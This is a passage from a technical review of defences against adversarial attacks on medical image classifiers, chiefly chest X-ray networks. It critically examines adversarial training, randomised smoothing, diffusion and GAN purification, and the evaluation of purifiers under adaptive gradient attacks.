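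That comparison was unfair to retraining alone because Rao and colleagues attacked the retrained network using its own gradients, but attacked the combination with images built on the undefended DenseNet-121. The table shows that PGD images built with the retrained network's gradients lowered its AUROC by 0.069, while those built on the undefended network lowered it by only 0.023. The combination's AUROC may therefore have held steady only because images from the undefended network transferred poorly. An attacker who knew about both the retraining and the deflection could do much more harm.

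The study's conclusion that oversized changes weaken attacks also calls for caution. Under PGD, the undefended network's AUROC began to rise again once the budget reached 0.3, or 77 grey levels. The attack's search probably got stuck, as with the plateau in the experiment that Ashraf and colleagues describe.

### Later retraining and synthetic images

Later work has tried to keep the protection while avoiding its drawbacks. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on nearly 200,000 CheXpert radiographs with a perturbation budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. Attacks then caused only limited damage. The method also uses dual batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values separately for clean and attacked images so that the attacked images don't distort how it handles the clean ones.

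*SEDA* (Imam, 2023) combined adversarial training with defensive distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs so that it responds more smoothly to small changes in the input. On tuberculosis radiographs, the system was 9 per cent more robust than SEViT, an earlier defence for vision transformers, and 70 times lighter. But distillation needs careful testing, because Carlini and Wagner showed that stronger attacks can break it even when weaker ones fail.

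Rodriguez and colleagues note that early models trained on simple attacks remained vulnerable to stronger ones, so later developers switched to PGD. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* nevertheless describes retraining a ResNet-18 with FGSM images. A good result against FGSM after such training would be weak evidence of robustness to PGD.

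Some results are also hard to compare because they are summarised as a share of the classifier's original performance. *Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging* (2024) reports that a retrained pneumonia classifier kept more than 90 per cent of its performance under attack. A classifier that kept 90 per cent of its accuracy would fall to 85.5 per cent if it started at 95 per cent, but to 72 per cent if it started at 80 per cent.

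Adversarial training also tends to overfit, so the classifier gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting them on new ones. More images should help, and a generative model can supply them. Bayat and Rish (2024), in *Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data*, found that synthetic images significantly improved adversarial training but not ordinary training. For photographs, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports a robust accuracy of 71.54 per cent on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

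The Synthetic-Augmented Adversarial Training framework (SADA, 2024) applies this idea to chest X-rays, combining FGSM training with radiographs from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* reports that it improved robustness and generalisation. The results on photographs make this plausible, but radiographs carry the extra risk that the generator fails to draw a disease and the classifier learns from a wrong label. Because the training uses only FGSM, it is also unclear how well the classifier would resist PGD.

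### The 2026 hybrid of a network and a random forest

*Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 under attack for its hybrid system, compared with 0.700 for adversarial training. The system is a detector whose only outputs are "clean" and "adversarial", so these figures do not measure diagnosis.

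The hybrid combines a small convolutional network with a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees. The forest receives statistics instead of the image itself, including the asymmetry of the brightness values (skewness), the weight of their extremes (kurtosis), and how evenly the image's energy spreads across fine and coarse patterns (spectral entropy). The final score is

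0.4 × (network's probability) + 0.6 × (forest's probability)

and a score of at least 0.5 marks the image as adversarial.

Chahid and colleagues used a general collection of 14,410 radiographs from Aachen, with no chest disease to diagnose. The hybrid detected PGD images with an AUROC of 0.863 at a budget of 0.003 and 0.919 at 0.006, compared with 0.842 and 0.901 for the convolutional network alone. AUROC rises with the budget because larger changes are easier to detect, whereas a diagnostic classifier would normally get worse. There are no diagnostic figures for clean images to compare with the figures for attacked images.

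The comparison with adversarial training is also misleading. Adversarial training aims to make a classifier respond the same way to clean and altered images, so the trained network should be bad at telling them apart. A fair test would measure how many correct diagnoses each defence preserves and how many clean images the hybrid would hold back. In the main test, the hybrid raised 108 false alarms and missed 244 attacked images. The attacker also knew only the convolutional network, not the forest. Chahid and colleagues leave attackers who try to preserve the image statistics to future work.

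### Randomised smoothing

A defence that withstands every attack in an experiment may still fail against a stronger one. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness for each image. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which outputs the class f predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. The noise has standard deviation σ and is independent for each pixel. Developers usually train f on noisy images too, because it would otherwise classify them poorly.

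For a yes-or-no decision, let p be the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. The answer of g cannot change as long as the attacker's total change is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The total change is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula holds because an attack shifts the distribution of noisy copies without changing its shape. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily and most votes stay the same. In the worst case, f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attack, and a change of size d lowers the winning probability from p to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ), which stays above one half until d reaches R. This argument holds regardless of how f works or which attack is used.

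Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the software estimates it. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Classify a few noisy copies of the image and note the most common answer.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Calculate a value that p exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.
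4. If this value is above one half, use it as p and report the answer and R. Otherwise, give no answer.

With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is about 0.58. Changing every pixel of a one-channel 224 by 224 image by t gives an L2 change of √50,176 × t = 224t. The guarantee therefore covers changing every pixel by up to 0.58/224 = 0.0026, or about 0.66/255.

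The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p. Its last column gives the number of noisy copies needed to establish each value with 99.9 per cent confidence if f gives the same answer every time.

| p | R | Change allowed to every pixel | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.07/255 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.36/255 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.66/255 | 688 |
| 0.9999 | 0.93 | 1.06/255 | 69,075 |

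A guarantee of 0.66/255 is small, but it covers every possible attack at 0.3/255, a budget at which PGD defeated Ma's two-class network. It does not cover 1/255, though it does cover larger changes confined to a small area, such as up to 14 grey levels for every pixel in a ten by ten square.

More noise increases R but hides more of the image. With p = 0.99, covering a change of 8/255 at every pixel would need a σ of about 3, three times the full brightness range. Even σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which could easily hide a faint nodule. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) measured this trade-off on small photographs. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, the average radius for correctly classified images increased from 0.34 to 1.80, but fewer images were classified correctly. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), adding adversarial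 training to smoothing enlarges the guarantees, but several studies suggest an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

Such experiments usually report certified accuracy, the share of images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. Apart from the small chance of error in estimating p, this is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas an attack experiment gives an upper limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reported an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49 per cent for total changes below 127/255. A total change of 127/255, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, is about a third of a grey level per colour value.

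Floating-point rounding errors can invalidate the smoothing guarantee even though the mathematics is sound. *Sound randomized smoothing in floating-point arithmetic* reports a case in which they led to a certified radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. It also provides a corrected method that runs nearly as fast on images with a fixed set of brightness levels, such as 8-bit radiographs.

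### Certified results for chest X-rays

Very few certified results exist for chest X-ray diagnosis. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) describes certified defences as under-studied in medicine, and its own results are for segmentation, not diagnosis. *CalCErt* (2026) still describes work on certified robustness in medical imaging as having only recently begun. It adds a method for certifying how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy under attack.

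A related method, PromptSmooth, adapts the text prompts of medical vision-language models so that the models stay accurate on noisy images. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports that it does this with much less computation. The accuracy on noisy images addresses one obstacle to smoothing, since a model that can't classify noisy radiographs correctly will rarely reach a high p.

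Certification is also harder because a chest X-ray classifier usually reports many findings at once. A developer could certify each finding as a separate yes-or-no decision with its own radius. *MultiGuard* (2022) instead provides a provable guarantee for classifiers with several labels. Both approaches certify only that the answer is stable. If the smoothed classifier g misses a pneumothorax on the original radiograph, the certificate can guarantee that g also misses it on every nearby radiograph.

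## Purification experiments: cleaning the image before classification

A hospital that bought its classifier may not have the right or the data to retrain it. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, point out that one purification model can be used with many existing classifiers and can be trained without examples of attacks.

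The purification step has to process every radiograph because nobody knows in advance which ones an attacker has altered. Any diagnostic detail it removes is therefore also lost from unaltered images.

### Blurring, rounding and total variation

Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A blur with a width of s pixels reduces stripes that repeat every p pixels to exp(−2π²s²/p²) of their original strength. With s = 1, stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep 0.7 per cent of their strength, and stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 93 per cent. Blurring therefore removes fine adversarial changes, along with fine anatomy, but leaves broad changes almost intact. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, neither smoothing nor JPEG compression recovered more than about 12 per cent of the AUROC lost to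 any attack.

Another simple cleaner rounds brightness values. Ashraf and colleagues describe a 2020 defence for COVID-19 classifiers that maps ranges of pixel values to single values, both in training and in use. It raised accuracy on radiographs by up to 45 percentage points under PGD, though the conversion is slow. On average, rounding does not remove small changes, so it would give a linear classifier almost no protection. Suppose each range is 16 grey levels wide and an attack brightens the pixels by eight. About half of them stay in the same range and the other half move to the next one, a change of 16, so the average change is still eight.

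Total-variation minimisation is more selective. It looks for an image z that stays close to the received image x′ but has less variation between neighbouring pixels:

minimise Σ (zᵢ − x′ᵢ)² + λ · TV(z)

TV(z) adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of the cleaning. Along a row of ten pixels, an attack that alternates between +8 and −8 adds 9 × 16 = 144 to the total. A single edge of 100 grey levels adds 100 whether it is sharp or gradual, so blurring it does not lower the total.

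Small, faint objects lose a larger share of their contrast. For a uniformly bright disc of radius r on a plain background, the minimum lowers the disc's contrast by λ/r. With λ = 40, a disc of radius 20 pixels loses two grey levels and one of radius 4 pixels loses ten, which could be most of the contrast of a faint nodule.

Kumar and Roopalakshmi (2026), in *Safeguarding Medical Images from Adversarial Intrusions Using Deep Learning*, put this cleaner in front of an EfficientNetB0 that separates pneumonia from normal radiographs. They report better accuracy under attack and strong performance on clean images. But they tested only FGSM and generated the attacked images before cleaning them, which makes it a grey-box test. We can also learn little about small nodules from a pneumonia task.

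### Denoisers trained on radiographs

A developer can instead train a network to do the cleaning. Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, tested a denoiser that estimates the attacker's changes so that the software can subtract them. They used FGSM and PGD to generate attack images against a VGG-19 classifier, with budgets between 0.8 and 8 (evidently grey levels). They trained one version of the denoiser to make the cleaned pixels match the original pixels, a second to make VGG-19's raw scores on the cleaned image match its scores on the original, and a third to do both.

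They then tried each version in front of VGG-19 and in front of COVID-Net, the public network that Hirano and colleagues attacked. Without an attack, accuracy was 91 per cent for VGG-19 and 87 per cent for COVID-Net. Accuracy under attack, in per cent, was:

| Denoiser | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 64 |
| Matches pixels | 8 | 64 |
| Matches VGG-19's scores | 82 | 33 |
| Matches both | 76 | 38 |

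The denoiser greatly improved VGG-19's performance but made COVID-Net's much worse. After denoising, COVID-Net had an F1 score of 0.50 for normal images and zero for both COVID-19 and pneumonia. A classifier that labels everything normal gets those scores when the three classes are equally common, so denoising seems to have made COVID-Net classify every diseased image as normal.

Kansal and colleagues attribute the failure to the denoiser's dependence on VGG-19. The cleaned images also looked different from the originals. The denoiser may have learned to add a pattern that pushes VGG-19 back towards the right answer but might not help other networks. This weakens the case that a denoiser can work with any classifier, at least when it is trained through a single one.

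The paper calls the VGG-19 result "white box" because the denoiser protects the classifier it was trained with. However, the result is grey-box because the attacker knew nothing about the denoiser. The COVID-Net test used transferred attacks. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unattacked images after denoising, or the running time.

Ashraf and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 3,000 unattacked children's radiographs, divided equally among bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and normal. They intended it to remove attacks by compressing and rebuilding each image. But the encoded version has 56 × 56 × 32 = 100,352 values, twice as many as the 50,176 input pixels, so the network isn't forced to discard anything. It was also trained only to reproduce clean images, so it never had to remove an adversarial change.

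The results were poor. Across three classifiers and five budgets, accuracy was 28 to 38 per cent under attack and 31 to 49 per cent after cleaning. The largest gain was 16 points, and in one case cleaning lowered accuracy by four points. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33 per cent of the time.

Even these figures are doubtful. For clean images, Ashraf and colleagues report accuracy of 83 to 86 per cent but average recall, weighted by class size, of 0.33 to 0.38. Recall weighted in this way equals accuracy, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right. If the recall figures are correct, the classifiers were close to guessing before any attack, and the experiment tested neither the attacks nor the autoencoder. The attacked images came from a fixed set made without the autoencoder, and the paper gives no figure for clean images passed through it.

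### How diffusion purification works

Nie and colleagues proposed a cleaner called DiffPure, which drowns the attack in random noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. In the common version with separate steps, it works as follows:

1. Scale the pixels of the received image x′ to run from −1 to 1.
2. Add Gaussian noise up to level t.
3. Run the diffusion model's learned reverse process from level t back to zero.
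4. Give the result to the classifier.

Step 2 takes a single calculation:

x_t = √α_t · x′ + √(1 − α_t) · z

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, independent for each pixel, and α_t is the fraction of the signal's power that remains. It starts at one and falls towards zero as t rises. A noise schedule β₁, β₂, … sets how fast it falls, with α_t = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t). *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025), which works on brain scans, uses a common schedule in which β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so α_t is about 0.9 after 100 steps.

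Step 3 needs a network ε_θ that estimates the noise in an image. Its developers train it by adding known noise to clean images and minimising the squared error of its estimate. It needs no attacks and no diagnoses. Each reverse step subtracts a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise:

x_{s−1} = ( x_s − β_s / √(1 − α_s) · ε_θ(x_s, s) ) / √(1 − β_s) + √β_s · z

Nie and colleagues use a continuous-time version of the same process. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, robust accuracy was 70.64 per cent when the reverse process added fresh noise and 39.86 per cent when it had no randomness.

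Their argument for adding noise at all rests on a theorem. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noise up to level t, and q_t the same for attacked images. The KL divergence D(p_t ‖ q_t) measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it never rises as noise increases:

∂D(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t ≤ 0

Equality holds only when the two distributions are the same. With enough noise, attacked images therefore become nearly indistinguishable from clean ones, so a reverse process that works on clean images should also work on attacked ones. The theorem doesn't give the amount of noise needed.

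### How much noise hides an attack

If an attack on a 224 by 224 pixel radiograph uses its full budget of 8/255 on every pixel, it changes each pixel by 16/255, or 0.063, on a scale from −1 to 1, because the full brightness range on that scale is 2. With α = 0.9, step 2 shrinks this change to 0.063 × √0.9 = 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.1 = 0.316, about five times the size of the attack at each pixel.

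But the attack is a coordinated pattern over 50,176 pixels. If each pixel is multiplied by the sign of the attack's change there and the results are added up, the attack contributes 50,176 × 0.060, or about 2,990. The noise mostly cancels out and typically contributes 224 × 0.316, or about 71. The attack therefore still stands out along its own direction by about 42 standard deviations of the noise. Reducing this to one standard deviation would require lowering α to 0.005, and the noise would then hide the radiograph as well.

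Noise alone does not remove the attack, so the result depends on what the denoiser has learned about radiographs. The noisy image is about e⁸⁹⁰ times as probable if the pattern is present as if it is absent (the exponent is half of 42 squared). An ideal denoiser will still remove the pattern if, among clean radiographs, images with it are more than e⁸⁹⁰ times rarer than images without it. That threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because it amounts to a factor of only 1.02 per pixel. Speckle that follows a classifier's gradients looks nothing like anatomy, so a good denoiser will probably remove it. The denoiser would be much less likely to remove a pattern that resembled anatomy, and an attacker who knows about the purifier could look for one.

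### Erased nodules and invented findings

The same calculation is worrying for small signs of disease. Suppose the radiograph shows a round nodule with a radius of four pixels, about 13 millimetres across if the image covers 36 centimetres. The nodule is 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, more than the attack's eight, but it covers only about 50 pixels. After the noise, it stands out by 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 42 for the attack.

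The noisy image is then about 270 times as probable with the nodule as without it. If fewer than one in 270 training radiographs had such a nodule in that place, an ideal denoiser would more often leave it out than put it back. Real nodules vary in position, size and shape, so any particular one is probably rarer than that. Nie's theorem holds for any two sets of images, so noise also brings radiographs with and without a nodule closer together, to the patient's disadvantage.

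The reverse process can also produce a plausible radiograph that doesn't match the patient. If the noise hides whether the base of a lung is clear, and many of the training images show haze there, the purified image may show haze too. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) describes diffusion models as pushing unfamiliar images towards the nearest training images, and finds that they preserve images less faithfully than a non-diffusion purifier. A diffusion purifier trained mostly on healthy adults could therefore erase signs of a rare disease or alter the appearance of a child's chest.

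Choosing t is therefore a compromise. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. On their scale of 0 to 1, the best settings for small photographs were around 0.1. Larger attacks need more noise, and for one task on photographs of faces, where the attack budget was twice as large, they used 0.4 and 0.5.

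The second theorem limits how far a purified image can be from the clean original, but the limit is too loose to guarantee that purification preserves the nodule a diagnosis depends on. For a 224 by 224 image with α = 0.9, one term alone allows a total change of about 106. Spread evenly, that is 60 grey levels per pixel, compared with eight for the attack.

Finding out how often such losses occur would take an experiment, and accuracy over a whole test set is too coarse a measure. If only one radiograph in a hundred shows a small nodule, a purifier that erased every nodule would lower accuracy by at most one point. A better test would be to purify unattacked radiographs with known nodules and count how many a radiologist can still see. Healthy radiographs could be purified too, to check for added nodules. Bertrand and Cardei's mammogram results suggest the risk is real, since redrawing alone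 could lower their classifier's AUROC for cancer.

### Accuracy and speed outside the chest

DiffPure's published results are for photographs. On CIFAR-10, a classifier using DiffPure was 89.02 per cent accurate on clean images and 70.64 per cent accurate under attack with a budget of 8/255. The best comparable adversarially trained network, which used no extra data, scored 87.50 and 65.24 per cent. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 using DiffPure was 40.93 per cent accurate under attack with a budget of 4/255. These attacks took the purifier into account, although *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommends a more reliable way to run such tests.

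The purifier is slow because it runs a large network at every reverse step. Nie and colleagues state that purification time grows in proportion to t and rules out real-time use. Later purifiers are faster because they take fewer steps. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report about 0.2 seconds per image, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions a purifier that uses a single step. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, still call existing diffusion purifiers impractically slow. Their method adds more noise than usual, with a correction that keeps the result close to the received image, and reaches 44.23 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. None of these timings is for radiographs. A few extra seconds would probably matter little in radiology, where images often wait much longer to be read.

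Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023) ran an early medical test of purification in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a diffusion model on about 30,000 microscope images of lymph node tissue and placed it in front of a ResNet-101 that looks for cancer. The classifier was 87 per cent accurate on clean images and 6 per cent accurate after a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255. Purification in 40 steps raised accuracy on the attacked images to 75 per cent and kept accuracy on clean images close to the original.

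Their control separates the effect of the noise from that of the denoiser. Adding the same noise without removing it gave 58 per cent on attacked images and 66 per cent on clean ones. The noise therefore disrupted much of the attack, but the images became readable again only after denoising. This only partly fits the worked example, because the classifier evidently could not use all of the pattern that remained under the noise.

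Ankile and colleagues also saw that purification destroyed some tissue detail, and that with too much noise the model returned quite a different image. They call their attack adaptive, but the objective they give contains only the classifier's loss, so the 75 per cent is probably a grey-box figure.

### Defensive Diffusion on tuberculosis radiographs

Imam, Huzaifa and Azz (2023), in *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers*, applied the idea to chest X-rays and called it Defensive Diffusion. They used about 6,500 images labelled normal or tuberculosis, split at random into roughly 5,000 for training, 700 for validation and 700 for testing. Their classifier, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), had an accuracy of 96.3 per cent on clean test images. They attacked it with FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, all with a budget of 0.03, or about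 7.7 grey levels.

Their purifier blurs the image instead of adding Gaussian noise. The forward process applies one blur after another, and a U-Net, a network that outputs an image the same size as its input, learns to undo them. They compared three ways of using it:

- stop after the blurring and classify the blurred image
- restore the image gradually, over many steps
- restore it in a single step

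Blurring alone, with an ordinary filter, worked best. Under PGD, the transformer was about 85 per cent accurate on blurred images but only about 61 per cent accurate on either kind of restored image. The restoration step, which is the part of the method that resembles a diffusion model, therefore made the defence worse.

One reason may be that blur, unlike random noise, is largely reversible. It weakens fine stripes by a known factor, so a network trained to sharpen radiographs may strengthen what remains of the attack along with the anatomy. The U-Net could also have introduced flaws that caused the transformer to misclassify images. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on restored clean images and restored attacked images would help distinguish these explanations.

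Blurring helped a lot here but little in Pal's experiments, which is also odd. Tuberculosis in this collection may be recognisable from coarse features that survive a strong blur, whereas Pal's classifier had to score 15 diseases. The strength of the blur and the attacks also differed, so neither result shows how well smoothing works in general.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because Imam and colleagues report different baselines. They put the undefended transformer's accuracy under attack at about 55 per cent in one passage, about 20 per cent in another and 2 per cent for AutoPGD in a third. They also give its clean accuracy as 88 per cent in one comparison and 96.3 per cent elsewhere. Some of these figures may belong to different attacks, but the paper doesn't make clear which.

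The main competing defence, SEViT, adds extra classifiers to a transformer's intermediate layers. Without purification, its accuracy was about 94 per cent on clean images and 89 per cent under FGSM. Purifying the attacked images before classification lowered its accuracy in all three variants, which Imam and colleagues attribute to over-smoothing. Since SEViT mostly withstands the attack without purification, the purifier is probably removing diagnostic information, and it could do the same to clean radiographs.

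The paper contradicts itself on which defence performs better. In the discussion, the transformer with blurring scores one or two points below SEViT, but in the conclusion it scores more than two points above SEViT under PGD. The transformer with blurring is smaller, since SEViT used three extra classifiers of 625 million parameters each in the experiment. However, the paper reports no running times to support its claim of efficiency.

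Imam and colleagues also distilled the transformer into a small convolutional "student" network, which stayed above 80 per cent accuracy on the attacked images even without purification. But those images were built to fool the transformer, so the test measured only how well the attack transfers to a very different network. An ordinary small network trained on the original labels might have done just as well, and an attack using the student's own gradients might have defeated it.

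All the purification tests were grey-box, so the attacker had no reason to prefer the broad patterns that a blur leaves almost untouched.

### AdvPurify-GAN and the claim to be first

Zhang, Weng and colleagues published the newest medical purifier, AdvPurify-GAN, in October 2026 (*Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*). A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPurify-GAN on several datasets and report that it compared favourably with both adversarial training and other purifiers.

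AdvPurify-GAN claims to be the first work to use adversarial purification to make medical image analysis more robust. This is incorrect, because Ankile and colleagues purified pathology images with a diffusion model more than three years earlier, in January 2023. Imam and colleagues took a similar approach to chest X-rays later that year. Kansal's denoiser is older still, though it is not a generative model. AdvPurify-GAN may be the first GAN designed specifically to purify medical images, but that is a much narrower claim.

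Karami and colleagues had also already published a diffusion purifier, for brain MRI scans, in November 2025. Their system purifies only suspicious scans, which saves time and avoids losing detail in most clean images. Accuracy was 97.67 per cent on clean scans and 87.33 per cent under a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.015, compared with 98.33 and 49.50 per cent for an earlier defence.

Purification probably does not explain this 38-point gain. The system flags the 18 per cent of scans that a separate network reconstructs worst. If every scan in the attacked test set had been attacked, and the system flagged 18 per cent of that set, purification could have corrected at most that share. Most of the gain would then have to come from differences between the classifiers. Karami and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and the delay that purification causes to future work.

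They suggest GANs as one way to reduce that delay, since a generator can produce an image in one pass, though possibly with lower fidelity. Nie and colleagues compared purifiers on classifying whether a person is wearing glasses, with perturbations limited to 16/255. The best GAN-based purifier had a robust accuracy of 75.00 per cent, compared with 90.63 per cent for the diffusion model, and both were about 94 per cent accurate on clean images. Two other GAN-based versions were more accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell to 10.80 and 26.37 per cent under attack.

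GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the variety in its training data. In a chest X-ray purifier, the missing part could be a rare disease. *HQMSGAN* (Stanly, Selvaraj and Paul, 2026) presents a GAN purifier that runs partly on a simulated quantum computer. The paper mentions an earlier GAN of this kind that produced blurred images even of simple items of clothing.

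Zhang and colleagues say they tested with "standard attacks", a phrase Nie and colleagues use for attacks that ignore the purifier. If Zhang's attacks also ignored the purifier, AdvPurify-GAN's lead over adversarial training comes from comparing a grey-box result with a white-box one.

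## Adaptive attacks: testing purification against an informed attacker

An adaptive attack targets the purifier g and the classifier f together. If g is a blur or a single-pass denoiser, this is only slightly harder than an ordinary PGD attack, because the attacker can calculate the gradient through both at once. Diffusion purifiers are much harder to attack. Researchers took several years to learn to test them properly, and nearly all of that work used photographs.

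### Why the gradient goes wrong

A diffusion purifier removes noise in T steps, from the noisy image x_T to the clean image x₀. The attacker needs the effect of x_T on the loss, which is a product with one factor per step:

∂L/∂x_T = ∂L/∂x₀ · J₁ · J₂ ⋯ J_T

Each J_s measures how the output of step s responds to its input. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that a long product of these terms can shrink towards zero or explode. If every step shrinks the gradient by 5 per cent, only 0.6 per cent remains after 100 steps. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so shrinking every component equally would do no harm, but the signs become meaningless once rounding errors are larger than the components.

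Memory is a more practical problem. The usual calculation keeps every intermediate value of every step, and *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) puts the cost at up to 25 GB for just five steps on a 256 by 256 image. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 500 GB. Evaluators have therefore used approximations:

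- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the purifier normally but calculates the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged.
- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, and the attacker uses the gradient of this shorter purifier.

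*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested all three gradient methods against DiffPure, the purifier by Nie and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 81.45 per cent with BPDA, 74.38 per cent with the adjoint method and 46.84 per cent with the surrogate. The defence was the same each time, so the first two figures mostly reflect poor gradients.

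Exact gradients are also possible, through a technique called checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier, saving only the image after each step and the random noise used.
2. Calculate the classifier's gradient at the final image.
3. Rerun the last step from its saved input and carry the gradient back through it.
4. Discard that step's working values and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the received image.

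With checkpointing, memory no longer grows much with the number of steps, since a saved 224 by 224 grey image takes only about 0.2 MB. However, running time roughly doubled in the tests by Du, Hill and Cai (2026) in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Checkpointing can also corrupt the gradient. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that this can happen when rounding in a common software library makes the rerun steps use slightly different noise levels from the original ones.

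### Averaging over random runs

DiffPure adds fresh noise each time, so a change that works in one run may fail in the next. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over K runs:

gradient ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇L( f(g_k(x′)), y )

Here g_k is the purifier with the k-th draw of noise. *ADBM* (2024), for example, tested DiffPure with 20 draws at each of 200 attack steps.

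More runs make the average slope more precise, but the average can still mislead the attacker. Suppose brightening a region fools the classifier in half of the runs and darkening it does so in the other half. The slopes cancel out, so the attacker sees nothing to gain, although either change would work half the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by attacking selected runs instead of averaging over all of them.

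In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei compared the attack found by averaging over runs with the best attack on a particular run and found a correlation of only 0.17. An attack built for a different single run had a correlation of 0.08 with that best attack, so averaging helped only a little.

### Counting successes

Suppose an attacked image fools the system in 10 per cent of runs. If at least one error in ten runs counts as a success for the attacker, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The chance drops to about 0.015 per cent if the system takes a majority vote, because six or more of the ten runs must then be wrong.

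A hospital would normally process each radiograph once, so the average error rate over many runs is the best estimate of the risk to a patient. The worst case over repeated runs matters if the attacker can resubmit an image until the system errs. The evaluation should score unattacked images the same way, because the system could also misclassify a borderline radiograph in one run out of ten. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that variation in a diffusion purifier's output can cause errors on images that the classifier would otherwise get right.

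### DiffPure's robustness, 2022 to 2026

The next table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | One run | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | One run | 46.84 |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Own method, with an extra loss | During the attack | 46.88 |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Exact | Not specified here | 45.83 |
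| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | Any of ten runs wrong | 17.19 |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | Majority of ten runs | 39.45 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | Combined prediction of 50 runs | 42.75 |

Better gradients explain only part of the fall in accuracy from 70.64 to 46.84 per cent. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, and when Lee and Kim ran it with their own gradients, accuracy was still 63.60 per cent. The rest of the fall came from switching to PGD with averaging.

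Kang's figure is less reliable than it looks. The attack adds a loss that pushes the partly cleaned image away from the noisy image at the same noise level, which gives the attacker a signal at intermediate steps. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and purified each finished image 50 times, robust accuracy was 61.57 per cent, not 46.88. They warn that counting an attack as successful as soon as one purification run happens to fail exaggerates its strength. Kassis and colleagues found that, with correct gradients, the extra loss made no difference to the majority vote on CIFAR-10 and weakened the attack on one ImageNet classifier.

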